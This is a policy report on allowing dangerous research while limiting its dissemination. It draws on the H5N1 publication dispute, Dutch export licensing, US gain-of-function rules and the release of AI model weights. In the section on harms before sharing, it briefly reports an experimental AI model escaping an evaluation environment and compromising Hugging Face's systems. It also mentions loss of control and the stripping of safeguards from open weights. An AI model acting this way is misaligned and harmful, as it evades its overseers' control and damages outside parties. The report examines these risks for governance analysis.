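# Permitting dangerous research while restricting its spread: precedents from virology, nuclear secrecy and export control, and how AI model weights differ

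## What it means to permit research but restrict sharing

Governments can forbid research whose results could help people cause great harm, or they can allow it and control who receives the results. They have done the second in virology, nuclear physics and the export of sensitive technology, and American and Chinese export measures of 2025 and 2026 have raised the same question for artificial intelligence (AI). This approach works only if researchers can do the work without its results spreading beyond a limited group.

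*Conduct* here means carrying out the research itself: running the experiment, building the device, training the model. *Dissemination* means passing the results to others. American policy on the life sciences pairs the two in much the same way: a policy text by the U.S. Government (2013) makes funders, institutions and scientists jointly responsible for the "conduct and communication" of risky research. (Writers on AI regulation often use "conduct" differently. In the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the slogan "conduct, not code" refers to what people do with a finished model.)

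Most of the work at issue is *dual-use research*, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) defines it slightly more narrowly, as research meant to produce information that may protect national security or public health but may cause harm if misused. Banning such research is unattractive because it also means losing any vaccine or warning the research might have produced.

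### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory makes a flu virus that spreads more easily between mammals. Two research groups did roughly this with H5N1 bird flu before their papers caused an international dispute in 2011. The laboratory then has the strain in a freezer and knows which mutations made it spread more easily.

Suppose next that a physicist works out a design for a nuclear weapon but has no uranium or plutonium to build it. She has produced only information, which fits in a notebook.

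Finally, a company trains a powerful AI model. A language model turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with an enormous store of other numbers, and converts the result back into text. The stored numbers are the *model weights*, also called parameters, and they are saved as a file. Training sets them automatically, adjusting them bit by bit to improve the model's output. The working model consists of the weights, the architecture (which fixes the order of the calculations), and the code that runs the calculations. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Training takes a great deal of computing, but copying the weights takes about as much effort as copying any other very large file.

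A company can let people use its model in two ways. With *hosted access*, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers with accounts send in questions and receive answers. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download and run the weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", although the developer usually keeps back the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). An outsider can therefore run and alter the model but could not repeat the original training.

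### Three ways of sharing

Dissemination covers acts that differ a good deal in what the recipient ends up with.

One way to share research is to publish a description of it. The virologists can publish a paper that lists the mutations and the method, but a reader who wants the virus still needs a laboratory and the skill to make it. The company can publish a technical report on how it trained the model, but a reader who wants the model still needs the computers and the data. The physicist has produced only a description, not a bomb, so anyone who reads her notebook has everything she has.

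Another form of sharing is transferring a working object. The virologists can mail a vial, but the physicist has nothing to send until somebody builds the device. The company can hand over its weights, and if it puts them on a public website, it publishes and transfers them at once, because readers of the page can download the model itself. The recipient still needs hardware to run it. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for one recent open-weight model at 217 gigabytes, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups for this reason. But they add that a capable group can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the altered version for everybody else.

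The last is giving a person access without giving the object away. A visiting scientist works with the strain in the virologists' own laboratory, a colleague reads the physicist's notebook in her office, and a customer uses the company's model through an account. The giver keeps some power to end the access, although a visitor who loses her pass keeps whatever she has learned. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that a company that hosts its model can update its filters, watch how customers use it, close accounts or shut the whole thing down. It has none of these powers over a copy that somebody has downloaded. Zhang therefore places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which argues for such releases, also calls them irreversible.

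The American telecommunications agency NTIA observes, however, that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A take-down request or legal order might therefore reach some copies, but not one on a private machine that nobody knows about.

### Who could be harmed before anything is shared

A restriction on sharing protects people only from harms that pass through sharing, and the three cases come apart on this point.

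The virus can infect a laboratory worker, who can infect others. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council record that critics of the H5N1 work raised two worries: that the new strains might escape by accident, and that somebody might use the published results to do harm. Withholding the paper helps only with the second. The physicist's calculations can't hurt anyone while they stay in her notebook, so if she can keep the notebook safe, restricting sharing deals with nearly all of the danger.

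I think a trained model is closer to the virus than to the notebook, at least if it can act on other computers. A model file does nothing until somebody runs it, but developers run their models all the time to train and test them. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model got out of an evaluation environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had not released the model, so no rule about release would have protected Hugging Face. The Atlantic Council cites the episode against treating openness as the only source of risk. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy for its most capable models, Meta expects cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to come more often from hostile users of a deployed model. But it thinks loss of control (people becoming unable to direct or shut down a system) may be about as likely when a model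 is in use only inside the company.

### Why a developer might want two thresholds

A threshold here is a level of measured danger at which a developer has promised to act. Meta has one for deployment and another for development. It rates a model "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, and will deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk. It rates a model "critical" if continued development could itself create the danger, or if deployment would uniquely enable a catastrophe and no safeguard would help. Meta will continue developing a critical model only if it judges the catastrophic risks acceptable. The earlier *Frontier AI Framework* was blunter and said Meta would "stop development" where it could not mitigate a critical risk.

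Releasing a model's weights calls for a stricter risk limit than hosting it. Tse and colleagues argue that a provider's controls reduce some of the risk of a hosted model, whereas an evaluator of an open-weight model has to consider what a skilled outsider could get it to do by training it further. A model could therefore be safe enough to host but too dangerous to release. For such models, they suggest options including hosted access while the developer evaluates releasing the weights. They concede that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

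The Chinese developer Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August 2026 but planned to hold back the weights for two weeks for more safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Cornelißen reports that it did so because the model had become better at finding security holes than Z.ai had planned. The model used the same base as its predecessor, and Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows the first large run. Its score on one test of exploiting software flaws rose from 24.4 to 54.4. What Z.ai learned during the work therefore changed its plans for sharing, but only for two weeks, and it released the weights on 28 August. It had already acknowledged that it would then have no control over how people modified them, according to Axios'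 *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues cite the episode as good practice, but their judgment deserves slightly less weight because Z.ai co-wrote their framework.

One practical argument for separate research and release thresholds is that developers can test a model's dangers before deciding whether to release it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions to see how dangerous a misused copy could become. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe the exercise in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* and complain that no outsider oversaw it. Even so, a rule that halted all work at the release threshold would have prohibited the test that informed the release decision.

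For the most dangerous models, it may be impossible to restrict access and still permit research. According to Meta's framework, the security needed to prevent theft or misuse of a critical model could be incompatible with active development, which requires a broader team to work with the model. If a company must keep the weights from its own engineers, restricting access in effect stops the research.

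### Law, funding condition and request

Restrictions also differ in who imposes them and with what force. A legal restriction binds everyone in the jurisdiction, whoever pays for the work. Security classification and the regulation of dangerous pathogens are the traditional examples in science. American law on Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information, can apply even to a physicist working at home. Export controls can require a licence to send technology abroad without restricting domestic work on it.

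The US government's March 2012 policy on dual-use life-science research was a condition of funding, so it covered all federally funded research but not laboratories that relied on private money. A companion policy in 2014 gave research institutions a role in oversight because, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, they know their own laboratories best. The government had reason to regulate lightly, since a 1985 presidential directive, quoted by the National Academies, had declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

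A request to withhold details is not binding. When a federal advisory board recommended in December 2011 that the H5N1 papers be published without certain details, the researchers and journals could have declined. A request may carry more weight when it comes from the government that funds the laboratory. A company's promise about its own models is even weaker than a government request unless a law makes it binding, because the company can rewrite it, as Meta did with its critical threshold.

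### Four tests

This report uses the same four questions to compare regimes that range from a plea to journal editors to criminal law. The questions are specific to this report and have no standing in law or in the literature. They don't assess whether a restriction's benefits justified its harm to science.

| Test | An observation that would count as a pass | An observation that would count as a failure |
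|---|---|---|
| Does the regime have separate rules for conduct and dissemination? | The virologists may run the experiment, and need a further permission to publish the method. | One approval covers both, so officials can stop the paper only by stopping the experiment. |
| Did the separation last under pressure? | After a public outcry, officials tighten control over the paper and the strain while the laboratory keeps working. | Officials answer the outcry by halting the experiments. |
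| Did it bind people outside the jurisdiction? | A foreign company holding restricted weights applies for the required permission before passing them on. | A physicist abroad publishes the same weapon design, and the government that restricted it has no remedy. |
| Did the restricted thing stay restricted? | Decades later, people outside the authorised circle still do not have the design. | A copy of the company's weights turns up on a public download site. |

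A regime that has never faced a crisis is untested under pressure and shouldn't be counted as having passed. Any finding that something stayed restricted is also provisional, because a public leak is easy to see but an undetected theft looks the same from outside as a well-kept secret.

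## Asking scientists and journals to withhold results: the H5N1 papers

For about four months, the US government tried to keep parts of the two H5N1 papers out of print, relying only on a request. Both papers then appeared with their methods and data. The experiments stopped for a year, although the request had not covered them.

### Why nobody objected to the experiments

H5N1 began to devastate poultry in 1997. It rarely infects people, but Tu writes in *Between Publishing and Perishing?* that by 2012 it had killed roughly 60% of the 602 people whose cases had been reported to the World Health Organization (WHO). Nearly all of them had caught it from birds. Health officials wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to pass easily from person to person.

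The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel on the question in 2006, and the panel called for experiments. NIH then funded several, including one by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, reprinted from *Nature*, describes how the funding came about. Robert Webster, a virologist on the 2006 panel, recalls that it looked hard at biosafety (preventing accidental escapes) but that concerns about deliberate misuse "didn't really surface".

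They could have, because a list of worrying experiments already existed. After somebody posted anthrax spores to American public figures in 2001, Congress asked the National Academies how to identify and oversee dual-use research. The geneticist Gerald Fink chaired the panel that answered, and people call its 2004 report the Fink report. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny. As Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, sets them out, they are experiments that would:

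- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one virulent;
- make it easier to transmit;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help turn it into a weapon.

Paul Keim, who chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) during the dispute, says the flu projects matched at least two items on the list, host range and transmissibility. Most of the list describes *gain-of-function research*, experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. Van der Bruggen (2015) points out in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that this label covers a great deal of harmless work. A funder therefore could not simply have refused all gain-of-function research.

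But the Fink report was only advice, and no official had the job of comparing grant proposals with the list. The government created the NSABB in 2005, as the report had suggested, and in 2007 the board proposed guidelines for spotting risky projects at the earliest stage and strategies for restricted publication. According to Scientific American, these proposals were largely ignored because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures.

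Three Dutch ministers admitted in a letter of September 2012, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that the Netherlands had no policy for dual-use research at the application, laboratory or publication stage. The country did have a voluntary code of conduct on biosecurity, and Fouchier had sat on the code's advisory board. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, said in an interview for The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* that Fouchier had consulted it when he began the project and believed his work complied. Van der Bruggen explained that such a code makes people think about misuse but doesn't tell them whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

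### Two recommendations in four months

In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, and in October the US government asked the NSABB whether the journals should publish them.

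The board had faced a comparable question once before, in 2005, when it reviewed two papers on the reconstructed 1918 Spanish flu virus and recommended full publication, a decision that Keim now partly regrets. This time it spent five and a half weeks on the manuscripts and more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never before advised restricting a paper. It announced the advice on 20 December, and the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted it.

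NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that before these experiments, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so the result was an important warning. But the details would let others make such a strain, so the board hoped to publish the warning without them.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and about three dozen colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might produce H5N1 strains both highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease) and highly transmissible. In mid-February the WHO convened a meeting of Fouchier, Kawaoka and a group made up mostly of flu researchers. The two scientists presented unpublished data and explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which had not been clear to everyone. The participants favoured full publication, but only after further work on biosecurity and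 public communication. They also extended the pause, which ended in January 2013.

NIH asked the NSABB to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March the members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts, questioned both authors and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend communicating Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The department accepted the advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier's paper had to wait for the Dutch government's approval and appeared in *Science* in June.

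In its report, the board attributes the reversal to new information about the viruses and about the benefits of publishing. Several members also say they could recommend partial release in November but no longer had that option by March.

### Why partial release failed

The NSABB's advice was not binding, and American law would not have stopped the authors from posting the papers online. But defying the advice could have hurt their careers. Sandman (2012), in *Science versus Spin*, describes the likely effect on a scientist's career as daunting, and Tu notes that NIH, which manages the board, also controls a large share of the funding for this kind of research.

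Both research groups reluctantly agreed to the restriction, though a voluntary scheme might have been expected to fail at that step. The request failed later, when officials tried to carry it out.

They had to decide who would receive the full details, who would approve the recipients, and how the information would reach them. When the department adopted the recommendation, officials said they would try to set up a secure system for sharing the details with legitimate scientists and health officials around the world. No such system existed. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told a congressman that the government had never needed one, because the NSABB had never before recommended holding anything back.

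The journals also wanted a way to get withheld details to the people who needed them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that the journal's default was full publication because there was no other way to do this. Enemark cites a survey of 127 editors in 27 countries. Its authors expected most editors to take a similar position.

Choosing the recipients would have been hard even with a secure system. Tu estimates that hundreds of scientists would have qualified. The person best able to misuse the details is probably a trained microbiologist, who could also give a good reason for wanting them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. He had studied anthrax in US government laboratories for decades, and Tu asks whether a need-to-know test would have kept the latest research on it from him.

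The law made this harder still. The 1985 presidential directive on fundamental research let officials either leave results open or classify them, and the board's plan did neither. The Fink report had itself warned against creating a "sensitive but unclassified" category, because vague rules might drive good scientists away from the field. Classification was a poor fit for a manuscript from a Dutch hospital laboratory, particularly since, as Tu reports, many outside scientists already knew the methods and results.

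Withholding the results then brought them under export controls, as WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* describes. These controls can apply to information as well as equipment, but they normally exempt basic research. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained that the American exemption lasts only while researchers share their results freely. The two teams had agreed to limit access, and with publication on hold, both American and Dutch controls took effect, so the scientists could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad.

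The attempt to share the results with a limited group therefore made it illegal to share them with many members of that group without a licence, and each of these transfers required permission. Full publication would bring the results back under the American exemption, which the authors wouldn't need if they published nothing.

At the March meeting, the board saw a small example of what that involved. Officials had to obtain special licences from both governments before the foreign experts in the room could read the revised manuscripts. The experts read paper copies and handed them back. That worked for a handful of people over two days, but it would have been far harder for laboratories and health ministries on several continents, especially during an outbreak.

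Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to set up selective release quickly. He also raised a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of argument, WHO members had agreed on a framework for sharing flu samples and information. Indonesia and other countries where H5N1 was circulating had little reason to send samples abroad if Western governments then kept the results from them, and to their officials, redacting the papers sounded like withholding the results.

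The NSABB had to choose between releasing the papers to everyone or to no one. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said the government had earlier led members to expect that a system for restricted sharing would be possible. According to Scientific American, Keim and several colleagues still thought controlled access would have been best. The board's report called for such a system, and its dissenting members agreed that one was needed.

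Enemark later designed a "permit for targeted export". A scientist would give the government a list of named recipients, and a single permit would cover them all, instead of a separate licence for each. The government would pay for the transfer and deposit the findings with the UN office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, so that other states would have less reason to suspect a secret weapons programme. The scheme would still depend on every recipient keeping the details private, and it would not protect them from freedom-of-information requests abroad.

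### The case for withholding

The argument for keeping the details back has four premises, and its opponents attacked every one.

*The virus was dangerous.* H5N1 killed most of the people with confirmed infections, and Fouchier had apparently removed the main obstacle to its spread. His supporters answered that official figures miss mild cases, so the true death rate is probably much lower, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They also pointed out that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air died.

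The NSABB's majority accepted much of this and concluded that the viruses did not seem to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's modified viruses looked as pathogenic as the natural strain they came from. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no new data suggesting otherwise. Kawaoka had worked with less virulent strains, so his virus caused little concern by this stage and the vote on his paper was unanimous.

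Fouchier had made the facts harder to judge. According to Sandman, Fouchier first described his virus as spreading as efficiently as seasonal flu, and he did not correct several press reports that it killed ferrets that caught it through the air. From February 2012, once the controversy threatened publication, he disputed both claims. He was entitled to correct the record, but the board had less reason to be reassured because he needed its approval.

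*The paper would help somebody make the virus.* Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the NSABB, at first opposed redaction but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work. Fouchier replied that the methods were already in print, so a person with bad intentions did not need his paper. Enemark has a good answer: collecting scattered findings and putting them in a clear order takes time and skill, and a published paper does that for its readers. He also gives weight to a counterargument from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on weapons programmes, which found that organisation and management strongly affect whether people can use the knowledge they acquire, and those are difficult to copy from a journal.

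One argument for withholding the results was that somebody would misuse them or handle the virus badly. Nobody could credibly estimate the risk of terrorism, but experience gave at least some basis for estimating the risk of accidents. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of a scientist somewhere becoming infected by accident approaches 20% over ten years. Publication could add to that risk by encouraging less careful laboratories to repeat the experiment. Fouchier maintained that research had never started a pandemic, but some scientists think the flu strain that returned in 1977, after an absence of about twenty years, escaped from a laboratory. Others reject this.

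*Publication is irreversible.* Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, liked to say, "You can't unring a bell." This supports waiting when the facts are uncertain, because the board could release a withheld paper later but could never recall a published one. Enemark objects that pandemic damage is not irreversible in the way that some environmental damage is, because a pandemic eventually ends and governments can soften its effects. This objection is weak because deaths are permanent, and Osterholm was talking about the information. A better objection is that waiting does harm if the details would help prevent a natural pandemic in the meantime.

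### The case for publishing

The harm from delaying publication depended on what health officials could do with the papers. Fouchier said that if they knew which genetic changes to look for, they could spot a dangerous strain in birds early and try to eradicate it. The NSABB's majority found this argument more convincing in March than it had before, partly because of new, unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in the field.

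The dissenters argued that wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, so watching for the published changes could distract from more important ones. They also argued that even if the published changes were the right ones to watch for, existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it had spread. Keim had made a similar point earlier, and doubted that the available vaccines and drugs would stop a pandemic even if surveillance caught it in time.

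Supporters also wanted to use the findings to test vaccines and antiviral drugs against the altered virus in advance. Fouchier thought this could save months. But vaccine developers are a fairly small and identifiable group, so their needs supported selective release at least as much as full publication. The surveillance argument supported full publication more strongly, because the people who needed to recognise a dangerous strain worked in many countries, some of which had little trust in American gatekeepers.

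The most robust argument for publishing concerned international cooperation, because it didn't depend on the laboratory mutations matching those in nature. If Indonesia stopped sharing samples because it believed Americans were hoarding results, surveillance would suffer whatever the papers contained. The dissenters agreed that cooperation was essential and doubted only that its benefits would come soon.

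Neither side had strong enough evidence to settle the matter. Sandman complains that experts' answers to unrelated technical questions matched their views on publication suspiciously well. Some supporters of publication said both that H5N1 was not very dangerous and that the papers were vital for averting a horrific pandemic. Enemark notices the same tension in the official decision. If the virus was milder than people had feared, publishing was less risky but also less useful.

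The board's process did not inspire much confidence either. Osterholm complained in a leaked letter that the March presentations were one-sided, and the NIH official who ran the board rejected this. Imperiale, who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of offending NIH had crossed his mind. Keim said that even the twelve members in the majority were uneasy about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. Some of them would probably have chosen controlled access if it had been available, so the 12 to 6 vote is poor evidence that the board had come to consider the details safe.

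### The Dutch licence

The Dutch government had the binding power that the NSABB lacked. According to The Trench, many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but found only one legal tool, a 2009 European Union regulation that required a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU. The list included highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. Under Dutch law, a deliberate or seriously negligent breach could bring up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. No European government had applied the regulation to a research manuscript before.

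The licence covered sending the manuscript from Rotterdam to an American journal. Fouchier told NPR, in a report carried by WRVO, that once he formally submitted his revised paper, *Science* would have a constitutional right to print it. The Dutch therefore had to stop the paper before he sent it. He held back the revision while he disputed the requirement, and at a meeting in London that April he apologised for being unable to discuss his work in detail.

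Fouchier also threatened to publish without permission. In April 2012 he told *Nature* that he would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript" (quoted in Grant, *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*). On 23 April the government held a closed meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts. Fouchier then applied under protest, and on 27 April the minister responsible, Henk Bleker, granted the licence.

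Bleker's statement cited freedom of research, health and safety, as well as the NSABB's favourable advice and the US government's acceptance of it. The Dutch decision was thus less independent than the law suggests. The NSABB, which had no power to forbid anything, had helped to decide how the Dutch government used a legal power backed by prison sentences.

Erasmus then challenged the requirement, arguing that Fouchier's work fell under the regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem disagreed. It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons. The court said Fouchier had gone beyond known methods, and it took the willingness of *Science* to publish his work as a sign of that. It also held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal,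 and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic.

Parts of this reasoning would apply well beyond bird flu. Journals generally want new findings, so if a journal's interest counts against the public-domain exemption, few unpublished papers will qualify for it. In CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, Fouchier said that hundreds of papers a year on listed microbes would need permits across the EU. He added that the ruling would not affect his plans for H7N9, another bird flu that had recently infected people in China, because H7N9 was not on the list. The court had a better case on basic research. Van der Bruggen observed that Fouchier called his work fundamental in the licence dispute but elsewhere said it was aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines.

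Erasmus appealed, and in the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam court of appeal annulled the Haarlem judgment. (Enemark dates the decision to 18 June, van der Bruggen's slides to 22 June and The Trench to 15 July.) The appeal judges held that the district court should never have ruled on the matter, because Fouchier had asked for a licence and received it, and so had suffered no damage that a court could remedy. They did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

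The judgment was open to different interpretations. The Haarlem ruling no longer stood as a precedent, and van der Bruggen told a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in August 2015 that the legal basis for licensing publications remained unclear. Two months later the Dutch health minister told parliament that the judgment left the licensing system in place and that researchers still had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*). A scientist who wants to contest the rule would apparently have to refuse to apply for a licence, or be denied one, before a court would hear the argument. Van der Bruggen also pointed out that a paper in a Dutch journal formally needs no export licence, even though anyone in the world could read it online within minutes.

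### The four tests

*Does the regime have separate rules for conduct and dissemination?* The Netherlands did, almost by accident. Safety rules governed Fouchier's laboratory, and nobody accused him of breaking them, but he needed a further licence to send the paper abroad. The US had binding safety rules for the laboratory but only made a request about publication, so it meets this test weakly at best. Van der Bruggen thinks people had not realised before that guarding a laboratory and guarding its findings require different rules.

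The separation between allowing the research and restricting the spread of its results did not last under pressure. The researchers stopped the experiments within a month of the NSABB's announcement, and by the time they resumed, both papers had been in print for months. The pause was their own decision, so it doesn't show a government abandoning the separation. The government's policy of 29 March 2012 comes closer to showing that, because it required agencies to look for dual-use risks in the projects they funded. The NSABB also wanted a detailed analysis of the riskiest flu experiments before anyone conducted them.

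A practical reason to intervene earlier was that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the funder has paid for the work, the virus exists, and colleagues have heard about the results. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University scientist who wanted the research to end, called controls on publication "utterly futile".

*Did it bind people outside the jurisdiction?* The NSABB's advice was not binding on anyone, in the United States or abroad. It influenced Fouchier in Rotterdam because NIH had paid for his experiments and he wanted to publish in an American journal. A laboratory with its own money and a journal elsewhere would have had less reason to follow it. The Dutch licence bound Fouchier but not Kawaoka, whose related paper appeared five days after Bleker's decision.

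The details that the board tried to withhold in November were published by the following June. A narrower restriction may have lasted longer. In March the board advised Fouchier to omit any further information that would help someone build a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne. According to Osterholm's letter, Fouchier had told the meeting that he already had such a result, and Osterholm expected it to be the next manuscript to come before the board.

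## From restricting publication to restricting experiments: US gain-of-function oversight

The March 2012 policy, which required funding agencies to look for dual-use risks in their own projects, was the first of seven steps in US oversight. In the seventh step, in July 2026, the government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" outright.

| Step | Research covered | Who decided, and when | Publication |
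|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins | Funding agencies, for proposals and work under way | Agencies could request redaction or classify the work if other measures failed |
| H5N1 funding review, February 2013 | Proposals likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | The health department, before funding | Researchers had to expect to share results broadly |
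| Funding pause, October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | The White House, before new funding; a voluntary halt for existing projects | No rule |
| Review framework (P3CO), 2017 | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | A department panel advised and the funding agency decided, before funding | Researchers had to expect to communicate results responsibly |
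| Dual-use and enhanced-pathogen policy, 2024 | More agents, in two tiers of risk | Researchers and institutions first, then agencies, before and during the work | Part of each project's plan for reducing risk |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | The president, for proposals and work under way | No rule |
| Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, July 2026 | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | Researchers, institutions, agencies and a new federal board, before and during the work | Voluntary for journals; grant terms can limit sharing |

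### Review before funding

The 2012 policy still let agencies intervene at the manuscript stage. An agency that found a worrying project could have the researchers change the experiment or work under tighter containment. If that wasn't enough, it could classify the work, withdraw funding or ask the researchers to redact their papers.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) soon began to consider publication before it funded H5N1 experiments. From February 2013, it would fund experiments likely to make the virus spread through the air between mammals only if they met seven criteria. Among other things, the expected virus had to be one that could also evolve in nature, no safer method could answer the same question, and the researchers had to expect to share their results broadly. Officials had just learned that they had no workable way to share results with only selected people.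 The sharing criterion let them avoid this problem by refusing to fund work they wouldn't want published, although they had to guess what an experiment would find.

Laboratory accidents prompted the next change. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) admitted that one of its laboratories had passed possibly live anthrax to colleagues who thought it was dead, and that another had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Government scientists also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS, citing recent accidents in federal laboratories. During the pause, which lasted until December 2017, the NSABB concluded that some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks.

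The 2017 framework, known as P3CO (for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), replaced the pause with case-by-case review. It covered only enhanced pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. Few proposals fitted that description, and only a handful reached the HHS panel. In 2019, seven years after the dispute over Kawaoka's and Fouchier's papers, *Science* reported that HHS had reviewed and approved new H5N1 projects by both scientists.

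That position became harder to hold after the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) describe how "gain-of-function" had become a catch-all phrase, and how uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19 added to the political division over it. The Biden administration's 2024 policy combined the dual-use and enhanced-pathogen rules and widened them. In October 2024, the three researchers brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists in Reno to discuss how they would apply it. The participants supported the policy's aims but found it badly written and hard to interpret, and one feared that two institutions would read the same rules in opposite ways. They were invited through professional networks and weren't a random sample, but they were the sort of people who would have had to carry out the policy.

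They never had to, because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It also required agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States until the new policy was ready, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Within two days NIH had stopped considering new grants for such work, Reason (2025) reports.

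OSTP missed the deadline by more than ten months. The Congressional Research Service noted that, in the meantime, it was unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, though officials released it on 28 July. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

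- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules);
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
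- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the policy and points out that most of this list appeared in the Fink report. Features that called for close scrutiny in 2004 can now disqualify a project from federal funding. According to Cobb's summary for scientific societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas the new policy starts from the possible consequences of the research.

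The seven outcomes alone would cover plenty of ordinary biology. For example, scientists often adapt a virus to mice to test drugs on the infected animals, and this changes which species the virus can infect. The policy therefore separates dangerous experiments from routine ones mostly by its condition about consequences. It defines these consequences as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and gives the example of a surge in admissions that impairs hospitals.

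The policy would probably prohibit Fouchier's experiment. Wain-Hobson believes that it prohibits work of this kind, and Fouchier plainly sought to make the virus more transmissible in a new host. A defender could argue that the consequences would have been limited, because the NSABB's majority had concluded that his virus did not seem to be both highly pathogenic and airborne. But the definition requires only that such research *could* do serious harm, and nobody knew how the virus would behave in people.

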